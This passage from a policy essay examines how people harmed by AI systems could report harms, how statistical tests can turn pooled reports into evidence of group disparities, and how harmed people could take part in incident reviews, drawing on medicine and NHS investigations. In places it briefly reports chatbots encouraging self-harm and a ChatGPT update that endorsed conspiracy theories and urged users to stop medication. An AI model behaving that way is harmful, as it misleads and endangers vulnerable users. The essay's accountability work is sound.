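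Anonymity has made sense for pilots and makes sense for AI workers, who risk their jobs by reporting. But the operator of a reporting channel cannot ask an anonymous reporter questions, tell her the outcome or pay her. A harmed person is therefore better served by confidential reporting, in which the operator knows her name but keeps it from others. The developer may still need her account details or the time of the event to find the relevant records, so she should be able to choose when to release that information.

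### What patients' reports of side effects add

Medicine offers the best test of whether reports from harmed people contain anything that professionals miss. Health professionals in Britain have long reported suspected side effects of medicines to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme, and patients nationwide have been able to do the same since 2005. In an evaluation for the British health service's research programme, Avery and colleagues (2011) compared about 26,000 reports from the first two years after this change, a fifth of which came from patients.

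Patients and professionals reported a similar proportion of serious reactions, but they reported different drugs and different kinds of reaction. Patients listed more suspected reactions per report, described them in more detail, and more often explained how the reaction had affected their lives. When the researchers added the patients' reports to the professionals', they found 47 possible serious reactions that the official product information did not yet list. These still needed investigation, since a report establishes only that somebody suspected a drug. Combining the reports also removed some of the statistical warnings that the professionals' reports had produced on their own, but it added more than it removed.

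A minor source of incident reports can be worth having for the detail it adds to known cases as well as for the new ones it identifies. In a fuller version of their paper, Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped to identify some. They found a similar pattern in aviation, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of the US regulator's reports of aircraft hitting wildlife and added information to another 7% that others had already reported.

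AI developers could expect at least as much from harmed people's reports, because developers usually see a system's output but not its consequences. Clearview could not tell from its own search results that Lipps had lost her home. But patients' reports about medicines work partly because patients know they took a drug and can read its name on the packet, whereas Kimberlee Williams did not know that software had picked her out.

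### Why people do not report

Nobody knows what share of AI harms goes unreported. Some of the reasons are fairly clear, though, and they call for different remedies.

Many harmed people don't know that an AI system was involved, so a better reporting form won't help them. Deployers would have to tell them directly and name the system and its developer. That would go further than Fargo's rule on documenting face searches.

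Others don't know that a channel exists. In 2009, four years after the Yellow Card scheme opened to patients nationwide, Avery and colleagues found that only 8.5% of the public had heard of it. Even fewer people would know about an AI channel at first, since it has no equivalent of a pharmacist to mention it. In the United States, doctors, hospitals, poison control centres and state governments all pass on information about pesticide injuries, so an injured farm worker does not have to find the right agency. Public defenders, welfare advisers and doctors could do the same for people harmed by AI.

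Forms that require technical knowledge probably deter people too. A better form would ask what happened, when, and how it harmed the person, and leave the operator to decide which legal category applies. It should accept reports of suspected harm, as the Yellow Card scheme does. MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines and medical devices, has separate forms for different groups, so consumers don't have to fill in the manufacturer's version.

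Individuals and companies often cite legal uncertainty and liability as reasons for not reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. That protection would leave harmed people worse off if it also kept the underlying facts out of court. A narrower version could shield the report itself while leaving logs and other records available as evidence. Harmed people who depend on the deployer, such as employees and benefit claimants, have reason to fear retaliation, and they need protection from it more than immunity from liability.

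People stop reporting when nothing seems to come of it. Some railway companies left the confidential scheme because they thought it ineffective. An acknowledgment, a named contact and a reasoned answer by a fixed date would give harmed people some reason to report. This would cost money, and a channel open to everyone will attract many ordinary product complaints. Operators could limit the cost by sending reports of death, injury, lost liberty or lost income to a human reviewer first and answering the rest more briefly.

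## How many individual reports become evidence of a pattern

Someone whose bank refuses her a mortgage learns only her own result. The bank may have had good grounds, or its software may reject people like her more often than other applicants with similar finances. She can't tell whether she has a grievance until she knows how others fared. Discrimination is especially hard to identify from a single case because lawyers and statisticians mostly define it as a difference between groups. Lawsuits over discriminatory algorithms often begin with one person's experience and proceed as class actions.

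### What a raw count mixes together

The easiest way to use reports is to count them and see whether the number grows. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that this count depends on at least three things: how much people use the system, how often it harms them per use, and how readily anyone reports the harm.

One of their examples is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, of which only six described individual people. Mengesha and colleagues then used OpenAI's published statistics and data on chatbot use to estimate that users sought this support in about 4 million conversations in 2024, with bad responses in 2.4 million, and about 12 million in 2025, with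 bad responses in 4 million. The estimated number of bad responses rose, but the share of conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%.

These numbers are rough because they assume every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues give only 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Still, the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for a dozen database entries to be close to a full count.

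Comparing complaint numbers between groups raises the same problem. If young people file a third of all complaints about a chatbot, that may be because they suffer more harm than others, because they make up a third of its users, or because they are quicker to complain. An organisation can find out how many of its users belong to each group, but it is much harder to measure how readily each group reports harm.

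### Deciding in advance what a pattern will trigger

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes what an organisation would need in order to do more than count reports. The organisation chooses one *evaluated system*, such as a particular chatbot or loan algorithm. The *affected population* is everyone who may report on that system, which can include patients or relatives as well as users. An *administrator* collects the reports, combines them over time and acts when they show a certain kind of pattern. The AI Incident Database doesn't fit this description because it collects news events about any AI system, and analysts can do little more than tabulate them.

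Dai and colleagues give four examples. Only VAERS, the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines, already runs in this way.

| System | Administrator | Who reports | Pattern that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (VAERS) | US health agencies | Patients, among others | A side effect occurs unusually often | Further research, public notice |
| A bank's loan algorithm (hypothetical) | Non-profit organisation | Loan applicants | One group suffers disproportionate harm | Gathering evidence for a lawsuit |
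| AI that writes up doctors' appointments (under study) | Hospital system | Health workers who use it | Errors of a kind that could endanger patients | Guidance for staff, feedback to the developer |
| ChatGPT (speculative) | OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Widespread dangerous behaviour | Return to an earlier version |

The last two examples leave out people affected by someone else's use of the system. Patients can't report errors in their own notes, and relatives of ChatGPT users can't report at all.

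An organisation can handle each complaint properly and still miss what the complaints have in common. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the financial company concerned, which has to respond. Researchers have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. The agencies behind the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for health problems that are reported unusually often, and have discovered several side effects that way. An organisation could both respond to each complaint and look for patterns. A harmed person would benefit from both, since an answer to her own complaint won't tell her whether others had the same problem.

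Social media can turn individual reports into evidence of a pattern, though only crudely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Likes and reposts made it obvious that many people had the same problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But this works only for failures that are widespread and make good posts. At about the same time, people on Reddit described how long conversations with ChatGPT had fed severe delusions, and OpenAI took no comparably decisive action. Dai and colleagues suspect that individual stories were less persuasive as evidence about the system, though they acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix.

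What reports achieve depends heavily on who runs the reporting system. A developer can undo a bad update within days, but it can also ignore the results or keep them to itself. Outsiders can publish what they find but have less information, power and money. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. Ride-hailing drivers had more success with FairFare, a tool that pools data on their pay. They used its statistics to organise, and the statistics directly influenced legislation.

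### What a group's share of reports can show

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out when excess reports from one group imply excess harm to that group. Their method compares the group's share of all reports with its share of the affected population, and also requires two other quantities.

*Relative risk* is how often a group suffers harm, divided by how often the whole population does. *Reports per harm* is the number of reports a group files, divided by the number of harms it suffers. False reports count too, so filing many of them raises a group's reports per harm. The administrator must assume that the group's reports per harm are at most *b* times the population average.

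The argument then takes three steps:

1. Divide the group's share of reports by its share of the population. The result equals the group's reports per member, divided by the whole population's reports per member.
2. Reports per member equal harms per member times reports per harm. The ratio from step 1 is therefore the group's relative risk, multiplied by its reports per harm relative to the average.
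3. If the ratio is at least β, and the group's reports per harm are at most *b* times the average, then its relative risk is at least β/*b*.

Suppose a system has 100,000 users, 20,000 of whom belong to one group, and that group files 152 of the 400 reports. The group makes up 20% of users but files 38% of the reports, a ratio of 1.9. Equivalently, it files 7.6 reports per thousand members, against an average of 4 per thousand across all users.

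Some of that excess could be due to chance. For a share of 38% in 400 reports, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 34%. Dividing that bound by 20% gives a ratio of at least 1.70. If the administrator assumes that the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, the group's relative risk is at least 1.70/1.25, or 1.36, meaning that it suffers harm at least 36% more often than the average user.

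If *b* could be as high as 2, the bound falls to 0.85, and we can't conclude that the group suffers more harm than anyone else. It might suffer no more harm but report twice as much of it. Whether the 400 reports are good evidence therefore depends on an assumption about reporting behaviour that the reports can't confirm.

The comparison also works poorly for large groups, because the population average includes the group itself. Even if a group that makes up 60% of users files every report, its reporting rate is only 1.67 times the average, however badly the system treats its members.

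### Checking as the reports come in

The figure of 1.70 is valid only if the administrator decided beforehand to test the data once, after 400 reports. In practice, reports arrive over months, and waiting could leave a dangerous pattern unexamined. But each additional test increases the overall risk of a false alarm. If a group's true ratio is exactly at the threshold, a test with a 5% risk of false alarm when run once will almost certainly raise one eventually if the administrator repeats it after every report.

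A *sequential test* demands stronger evidence at each look, so that the risk of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. Dai and colleagues tried two kinds. The simpler one counts the reports from each group and flags the group when the count passes

*t*β*p* + *C*√(2.07 *t* ln(*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)²/α))

Here *t* is the number of reports so far, *p* is the group's share of the population, *k* is the number of groups under test, and α is the acceptable risk of any false alarm. The part before the plus sign is the expected count for a group exactly at the threshold, and the rest allows for chance variation. In the strict version, *C* is ½. A faster version uses a smaller *C*, but its guarantee is only approximate and requires many reports.

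With α at 5%, the strict formula sets a margin of 40 reports in the example. The group's 152 reports now support a ratio of only 1.40, and with *b* at 1.25 the relative risk is at least 1.12. If the administrator were watching 29 groups instead of one, the margin would grow to 48 and the relative risk would be at least 1.04. Continuous checking removes most of the apparent excess here, although more reports would restore it.

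The other test works like a gambler who bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from the group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to make money if the group's true ratio is at or below the threshold. With 29 groups and α at 10%, the administrator flags a group once the gambler has turned $1 into $290. The chance of ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290 for a group below the threshold, so the chance of wrongly flagging any of the 29 groups is at most 10%. The gambler adjusts the size of the bets as evidence builds up, so this test usually needs fewer reports than the strict counting test.

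### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried these tests on two problems whose answers they already knew. One was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that Covid-19 vaccines sometimes cause in young men. They took the VAERS reports from 2021 that mentioned it, in order of arrival, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex.

They set β at 2, assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the rate at which the population files reports of any kind. Under that assumption, false reports alone can't produce a ratio above 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports. The fast counting test flagged the same group after 34 reports, and the strict one after 69. The betting test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the alarm for young men by about two weeks, to 5 April.

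At that stage doctors were publishing individual cases, and studies that identified young men as the group most at risk came later. So the tests might have saved time, but Dai and colleagues had the benefit of knowing which side effect to look for. The reports also came partly from health professionals and manufacturers, who are legally required to file some of them, and an AI reporting scheme might have no equivalent.

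The mortgage experiment is harder and closer to AI. A 2021 investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used the records of 183,000 applicants to three large lenders to test whether complaints could have revealed such disparities. They defined harm as being refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and formed 115 groups from combinations of race, sex and age.

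No applicant had filed a report, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In one, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In another, every refused applicant complained. The least favourable pattern reversed the first, so most complaints came from people the lender had better reason to refuse. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings of the reports, with α at 10%.

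| Who complains most | Highest reports per harm of any group, relative to average | Reports until first flag, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports until first flag, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

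The test found groups with a real excess of harm even where the inequality did not guarantee one. With β at 1.2 and *b* at 2.7, the guaranteed relative risk is only 0.44, yet the flagged groups had an average relative risk of 1.65. This is encouraging, but it is probably due in large part to the size of the disparities in these data. An administrator who had only complaints could not tell whether the disparities were large enough for the test to work this well.

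She could also pick the wrong test. When applicants with poor finances complained most and β was 1.6, the fast counting test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. In 100 runs with β at 1.8 and mostly well-founded complaints, the strict counting test never flagged a group within 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend the betting test, starting with a low β and raising it if alarms come quickly.

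Even a correct flag wouldn't prove discrimination. The measure of harm is the share of everyone in the group who were financially healthy but refused, so a group with unusually many healthy applicants could score high even if the lender treated all healthy applicants alike. Lenders may also have refused applicants for reasons other than debt. A flag is a reason to demand the lender's records, which could settle these questions.

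### What the administrator doesn't know

The administrator can't estimate *b* from complaints alone, but could do so by surveying a random sample of the affected population about who suffered harm and who reported it, or by verifying a sample of reports from each group. Both methods cost money, and a survey can't detect harms that people never noticed.

Underreporting can hide a pattern completely. A group that suffers twice the average harm but is half as likely to report it has a ratio of exactly 1, and the test will never flag it. The inequality gives a lower limit on a group's relative risk but no upper limit, so a developer can't cite the absence of a flag as evidence that its system treats everyone equally.

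People can also manipulate the result. Suppose the group in the example had filed only its expected 80 of the 400 reports. Fewer than 120 invented reports would lift its share to 38%. A company could also hide a real pattern. If the group's 152 reports were genuine, 360 fake complaints from other users would bring its share back to 20%. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which crowds flood a website with hostile ratings, as a realistic precedent. Honest people can distort the figures too, for example when a news story prompts one community to complain. The tests guarantee only that a group is over-represented among reports, and they assume that reports are independent, but reports from a coordinated campaign are not.

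Asking for a loan application number or a link to the conversation would stop many fake reports. But it would also shut out people who never used the system and have no such proof, so the administrator would need another way to check their reports.

The size of each group is often uncertain as well. If the group in the example made up 30% of users instead of 20%, the lower bound on its ratio would fall from 1.70 to 1.13, and with *b* at 1.25 there would be no evidence of extra harm. For the vaccine test, Dai and colleagues had vaccination figures by age and by sex but not for both combined, so they multiplied the separate shares to estimate the combined ones. They couldn't test for differences by ethnicity because the reports didn't record it. Developers of chatbots may not know their users' ages or ethnicities at all. The gap is wider for wrongful arrests, because the ACLU's count of fourteen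 publicly known cases can't be turned into a rate until police disclose how many people their face searches pick out, and who they are.

Collecting those details puts privacy at risk. A report that gives someone's age, sex, ethnicity, lender and date of refusal may identify that person even without a name, especially if their group is small. The tests need only a running count for each group, so an administrator could delete everything else, but would then be unable to verify suspicious reports or reply to the people who filed them. Having a separate body store names and case details would avoid some of this loss, provided that the people reporting trust it.

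### Overlapping groups

The administrator also has to choose which groups to compare, and testing one characteristic at a time can miss the people harmed most. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are female and a tenth are teenagers, evenly split between girls and boys. If teenage girls suffer harm three times as often as everyone else, the relative risk compared with all users is only 1.09 for female users, which would be hard to detect. It is 1.82 for teenagers, which could be misread as a sign that boys are in danger too, and 2.73 for teenage girls.

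In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to read 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their characteristics with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender, although existing risk assessments that consider combinations of characteristics look almost exclusively at race and gender. Such combinations amplified harm by up to three times for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour, and upper-class political elites.

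Political elites may appear on that list partly because politicians are frequent targets of deepfakes, but also because the database relies on news, and journalists write about politicians far more than about other people. Richards and colleagues warn that their counts of harmed groups in the same database don't represent AI harms in general. The findings of Bogucka and colleagues are therefore more useful to an administrator for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating relative risk.

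Groups can also be based on something other than identity. Dai and colleagues suggest sorting patients by the batch of a medicine they received, which could expose a manufacturing fault. An AI administrator could similarly sort by software version. In the hypothetical sepsis case, comparing reports by version and by the doctor's accent might have pointed to the transcription update, provided hospital staff reported the errors.

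Testing more combinations of characteristics raises the number of reports required only slowly, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups are a bigger problem. With the same ratio of reports to population, a group that makes up 5% of users may need about sixteen times as many reports as one that makes up 20% before the counting test flags it. A group defined by a rare combination of characteristics may never produce that many reports, and the administrator would have to investigate individual cases instead.

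## Harmed people in the review of incidents and the definition of failure

Investigators look into individual cases when statistics show a pattern, and also when there are too few reports to show one. An organisation usually decides during these investigations whether something failed, but seldom in a single deliberate judgment. A policy defines which events count, staff grade how serious each one is, managers watch a metric, and eventually somebody closes the case. A harmed person could take part in every step, but often hears only that the case has been closed.

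### How English hospitals defined a serious incident

Hospital investigations are the best-studied model. From 2010 to 2023, the English National Health Service (NHS) followed a national policy called the Serious Incident Framework. For *Closing investigations* (2025), Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff about the framework at six trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals and other services.

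The policy's definition of a serious incident took up almost two pages and focused on bad outcomes, such as unexpected or avoidable death, injury and abuse. A trust had two working days to notify the body that commissioned the care, and 72 hours to confirm that the event met the definition and choose a level of investigation. Internal investigations had to finish within 60 working days. The commissioning body then reviewed the report and closed the case once it was satisfied.

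Because severity triggered the investigations, one trust had to write 44 reports on pressure ulcers in one year, although the same five or six causes recurred. A staff member at another trust worried that a sudden run of falls on one ward could go unnoticed. How badly a patient is hurt depends partly on luck, so severity is a poor guide to how unsafe a hospital is. The 60-day deadline became the main measure of success because outside bodies monitored it. Staff described pressure to get a case marked green, for completed, regardless of what they had learned from it.

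Families who came forward late could also be shut out because the investigation had already closed. *Powerless or Powerful* (Mesinioti, Sheard and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, quotes a safety worker on families who asked to join two or three weeks after the trust had submitted its report, when the regional NHS body was sometimes unhelpful about reopening the case. Frontline staff mostly blamed deadlines for families' limited role, while senior managers more often said that involvement worked well and credited capable colleagues. The researchers interviewed only staff, so families could not say which account was closer to their experience.

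The table pairs each step with a plausible counterpart at an AI company.

| Step | English hospitals, 2010–2023 | Possible AI counterpart | How a harmed person could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Definition of a serious incident | List of harms that staff must escalate | Propose harms that the list leaves out |
| Severity | Degree of injury, then level of investigation | Priority score for a report | Describe the consequences before staff set the score |
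| Metric | Share of cases finished within 60 working days | Time taken to resolve a report | Have a case count as unfinished until she gets an answer |
| Closure | Commissioning body accepts the report | Engineers release a fix or reject the report | Comment on a draft, record a dissent, ask to reopen |

An AI company's severity scale could easily miss the people in the most trouble. If it counted affected accounts, the harm to Lipps would score zero, because she never had an account. Whoever set the score would need to hear from her about the consequences first. In the hospitals, many families had no part in these early decisions and could only read the final report or ask questions near the end.

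### The Learn Together programme

Learn Together, a five-year English research programme, tried to give patients and families a regular role in such investigations. In *The Learn Together programme (part A)*, O'Hara, Ramsey and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier research, analysed hospital policies and conducted 42 interviews. They then designed guidance with patients, relatives, hospital staff, investigators, lawyers and policymakers.

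Members of the group first received a set of cards telling the story of an incident. They played the investigator, and their choices determined which evidence they saw. They identified different failures depending on whom they had listened to. One concluded that a prescription error was the likely cause. Others thought the significant factor was a pharmacist who had noticed the error and mentioned it but had not challenged it.

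The group's most radical idea was to let patients lead investigations. It chose to develop information and training first, because members agreed that other changes would not work until everyone was better informed. They also had to consider what was feasible in the existing system. The resulting guidance leaves the investigator in charge. In its revised form it has five stages:

1. The investigator meets the patient or family, who describe in their own words what happened and what they need.
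2. They agree how they will work together and what the investigation will look at.
3. The investigator gathers evidence, including the family's account, and sends regular updates even when there is no news.
4. The investigator discusses the main findings with the family before handing over a draft report. The family can correct their own account, ask further questions and challenge anything else in the draft.
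5. The family receives the final report. The investigator checks whether they have remaining questions and tells them where else they can get help.

The second stage gives families some say in the scope of the investigation. In the other stages, the investigator listens to families and, if the job is done well, responds to what they say. People who join late go through the same stages, because many are in no state to take part in the first weeks.

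### What happened in 29 investigations

*The Learn Together programme (part B)* (Ramsey, Waring and colleagues, 2025) followed the first version of the guidance for 15 months at four trusts and a national body that investigates maternity care. The researchers conducted 127 interviews, but only 12 patients or relatives took part, and in 20 of the 29 investigations they interviewed only the investigator. The study also had no comparison group. It is good evidence of how involvement goes right or wrong in practice, but it can't establish whether involvement makes care safer or prevents lawsuits.

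Some families were never invited to take part in the investigation. One investigator decided not to contact a patient's next of kin because the records described him as a friend and he had not known that she was in hospital. The two mental health trusts had traditionally sent families a letter and treated silence as a refusal. When one trust began to assume that families wanted to be involved unless they declined, more families took part.

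Sharing the draft report was the hardest part. Neither of the physical health trusts had done it before. A patient at one trust complained that after a very long wait for the report, they had a week to respond, including a public holiday. The maternity body shared drafts routinely but called this a "factual accuracy check", so families could correct their own account but not comment on the clinical findings. One of its investigators questioned that limit. Families did challenge the analysis, and investigators sometimes had to change it because their clinical advisers had given them wrong information.

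Other drafts came back without comment. An investigator at another trust had to get a committee's permission to send a draft out, then heard nothing, and felt that it had only created work. In one case, giving the family extra time meant the coroner got the report too late to call witnesses. A family's comments can correct a serious mistake, but an organisation can't count on that in every case.

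### Compounded harm and the wider evidence

In *Humanising processes after harm part 2*, Ramsey, Hughes and colleagues (2024) identified six kinds of compounded harm from 42 interviews, 18 of them with patients or relatives. People felt powerless, inconsequential (because nothing changed), manipulated, abandoned, dehumanised, or disoriented by unmet needs.

Patients and relatives talked most about manipulation (29% of the relevant passages in their interviews), followed closely by disorientation. In the investigators' interviews, manipulation accounted for 8% and powerlessness for 36%. These are shares of passages from interviews with volunteers, so they don't measure how common each harm is. Still, investigators seem quicker to notice that families are excluded than that families suspect a cover-up.

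Many families felt that the organisation treated its report as the objective truth and gave them no right of reply. Some then turned to complaints or lawsuits. One relative felt pushed towards legal action to get a proper investigation, and said money was not the point.

The broadest summary of the evidence is *Patient and Family Involvement in Serious Incident Investigations* (Ramsey, McHugh and colleagues, 2022), a review of 27 qualitative studies, nearly half of them American. Most patients and families valued being involved, and most staff thought it improved investigations. Ramsey, McHugh and colleagues concluded that investigators must respond to people's emotional needs as well as the clinical facts, and adapt to what each person wants. Staff still feared litigation, even in programmes designed to encourage openness. Some patients and families said an open investigation made them less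 likely to sue, while others threatened to sue because nothing else got results.

The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies. They also noted that much of the research gave patients a minor role rather than treating them as active partners or decision-makers. The evidence is therefore much stronger for listening to harmed people than for giving them authority, mainly because few hospitals in these studies had tried the latter. Practice still varies widely in Australia and elsewhere, according to *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*.

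### User audits and maps of public algorithms

People without technical training have been identifying failures in algorithms for years. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named the practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. In one of their cases, a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping showed only Madland. Other users tried more photographs, compared results and posted evidence for and against a racial bias. Twitter said it had already tested the software for bias.

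An everyday audit has up to four phases: someone notices a problem, word spreads, people form and test explanations, and ideally somebody fixes it. Users control the first three, but usually only the company can carry out the fourth. Users also help define the failure because they choose what to test, unlike hired workers who carry out tasks that researchers have set. In another case that Shen and colleagues recount, developers spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that captions images. They learned only after its release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

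Later work has tried to make user audits more systematic. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes research into why users often find harms that experts miss. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system in which users compare generative AI outputs, discuss what they find, and file structured reports that others can verify. A three-week trial and interviews with industry practitioners suggested that the system helped users describe harms in ways developers could act on.

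All this assumes that people can test the system themselves. Lipps could not run her own photograph through Clearview's software, and welfare claimants usually can't test the program that assesses their claims. An August 2026 study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues), took another approach to such systems. It examined Avola, a program that applies welfare rules and advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible for benefits.

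The researchers drew a preliminary map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, based largely on the city's public register of algorithms. City staff, ombudsman staff and members of civil society groups then added what was missing. The researchers used the expanded map for a safety analysis, a method for identifying the losses to prevent, mapping who controls what, and finding potentially unsafe actions and how they could lead to a loss. The analysis revealed several risks that the register alone would not have. For example, a caseworker might refuse a claim because they trusted a recommendation based on outdated records, and the claimant might have no effective way to contest the refusal.

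Complaints about Avola go to the caseworker responsible for the claim, and the city did not track error rates. De Troya and colleagues therefore suspect that nobody analyses the complaints as a group, in which case a recurring fault could go uncorrected. They inferred this from interviews and documents and did not observe how the city handled complaints.

None of the eight participants took part as a claimant. The researchers chose people who already act for citizens and have the expertise to question an algorithm. That makes sense for finding technical gaps, but even the ombudsman staff thought the map neglected the human side, and one remarked that its only human connection was the meeting between citizen and caseworker. Claimants might have defined the losses differently, for instance by adding the weeks without income while they appeal a wrongful refusal.

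An AI company could also give harmed people seats on a standing panel. The compounded-harm study is a better model for this than a council of experts or a citizens' panel, such as the 16-person panel that advised the research programme behind *Powerless or Powerful*. The study's research team included four harmed patients or relatives, who were trained in the method and helped decide how to classify what interviewees had said. A company could similarly ask people with experience of AI harm to help write its categories and severity scale.

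### Should harmed people share authority?

The best practical reason to include harmed people is what they know. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* notes that they can describe the order of events, what staff told them and the consequences, which medical records may not fully show. An AI company's logs seldom show the consequences either. In two American studies that O'Hara and colleagues cite, patients and families identified three contributing factors on average. Relatives can know a great deal about the weeks before an incident even if they did not witness it, as in many suicides. Some hospital staff doubt that these relatives have much to add, which may be true of the final hours. Harmed people will usually know less than engineers about why a model produced an answer, so their judgment should carry most weight on whether the outcome was harmful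 and how serious it was.

The argument from legitimacy is that nobody should be the sole judge of their own conduct, as Fargo's police were at first. But a harmed person is not impartial either, and staff who may be blamed and users who benefit from the system also have a stake in the verdict. The argument therefore supports including harmed people in the decision but gives little reason to let them make it alone.

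Critics can fairly object that participants are rarely typical of the people harmed. O'Hara, Ramsey, McHugh and colleagues (2025), in *Co-designing and testing the learn together guidance*, acknowledge that ethnic minorities and poorer people were under-represented throughout their programme. User audits probably favour people with a large online following. But someone taking part in the review of her own case need not represent anyone else. Representativeness matters when a panel sets categories for everybody, and the company can then compare the panel's priorities with reports from the wider group of people affected.

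Hindsight is a problem for everyone in a review, including professional investigators, because the warning signs look obvious once people know that an arrest was mistaken. The English policy also selected cases by outcome. Hindsight is useful in judging whether the result was acceptable, but whether the people involved acted reasonably depends on what they knew at the time, and harmed people have no special authority on that question.

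Someone seeking compensation has a reason to want a finding of failure. The company has a reason to oppose one, and in an internal review it also employs the investigator. Excluding only one side would make the review less balanced. Both should declare their interests, and a person with an unsettled claim should not vote on a panel deciding similar cases.

The objection that taking part can cause people further distress is harder to answer. Ramsey and colleagues describe a bereaved woman who harmed herself after speaking to an investigator. Her partner's mother and sister wanted the investigator to stop sharing information with her, but she still asked for it. In the compounded-harm study, an investigator recalled contacting people who had already come to terms with an incident and could not see why anyone was bringing it up again. The best reply is that exclusion also causes distress, and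 that the harmed person is usually better placed than the organisation to choose between the two. Harmed people may need several chances to choose, because their answers can change over the months. Even then, some will regret having taken part.

Consultation without power can leave people worse off than no consultation if it takes up their time, distresses them, and only makes the company look responsive. The 2022 review describes hospitals inviting patients to take part after everything had been decided. Algorithm auditors have a related problem. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Rakova and Dobbe, 2023) cites a survey of 189 auditors and others in related work, in which the biggest obstacles were a lack of buy-in and of power to enforce anything. Consultation without power does sometimes change a result, as when the maternity investigators revised their analysis, but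 those families depended on the investigators being willing to listen.

### What gives a review force

Clear rules would make harmed people less dependent on a company's goodwill. A company that chooses its own panel can pick people who are unlikely to object. An outside body could instead draw members at random from those who have reported serious harm, and reserve places for bereaved relatives and people who never used the system. When an individual case is reviewed, the harmed person should have the right to take part. The company should contact her directly and keep the invitation open, since she may not have replied only because the letter was lost or came too soon.

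Pay and support affect who can take part. One patient in the compounded-harm study said the NHS referred other harmed patients to them for help, which they gave unpaid and in their own time. Panel members should receive a fee that does not depend on their conclusions, preferably from a fund the company finances but does not control. Someone taking part in the review of her own case also needs her expenses covered, a single point of contact and an independent adviser. Investigators need training too. Staff told Mesinioti and colleagues that trusts sometimes assigned investigations to people who had never done one.

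Without access to records, a harmed person can only comment on the company's summary of them. The Dutch register recorded that the city had carried out two risk assessments of Avola, but did not include their findings. De Troya and colleagues obtained one of them, in which the answer to a question about error rates was that errors were too marginal to quantify. A useful right of access would cover the version of the system, its inputs and outputs in the case, what staff did with the output, and similar complaints. Some of these records will contain trade secrets or other people's data, but an independent technical expert could read those in confidence and explain their implications to the harmed person. The company would also have to preserve the logs as soon as it received a report, because they might otherwise be lost.

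English maternity investigations offer a partial model for a duty to answer in writing. *Medical misogyny* describes directions from 2023 that require investigators to give the family a draft report and a reasonable time to consider it, take their comments into account and revise the report where necessary. AI companies could have the same duties, and could also have to give written reasons for every comment they reject. Giving reasons would take little effort when a comment is weak, and a harmed person whose strong comment was rejected could show those reasons to a regulator or a court. Harmed people should get at least two weeks to respond to the draft, which one Learn Together investigator considered ideal but could not offer.

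She may still disagree with the answer. A right to dissent would let her attach a statement to the final report, and any incident database that recorded the company's finding would have to mark it as disputed. One of Learn Together's principles is that no single account of an incident should take priority over the others. A report can follow that principle by printing both accounts, but the system must either stay in use or be withdrawn. If the disagreement is about whether the system is safe, someone outside the company should decide whether to keep using it.

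Finally, the harmed person should be able to have the case reopened if new logs are found or other reports show a pattern. Any time limit should run from the day she learns that an AI system was involved, which may be long after the harm. Staff will resist reopening cases if it hurts their completion figures, so the company should count a case as finished only once she has received a reply that gives reasons. The company should also set some limit on repeated requests, because staff under investigation need the matter to end too.

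## What hospitals learned about disclosure, apology and early offers

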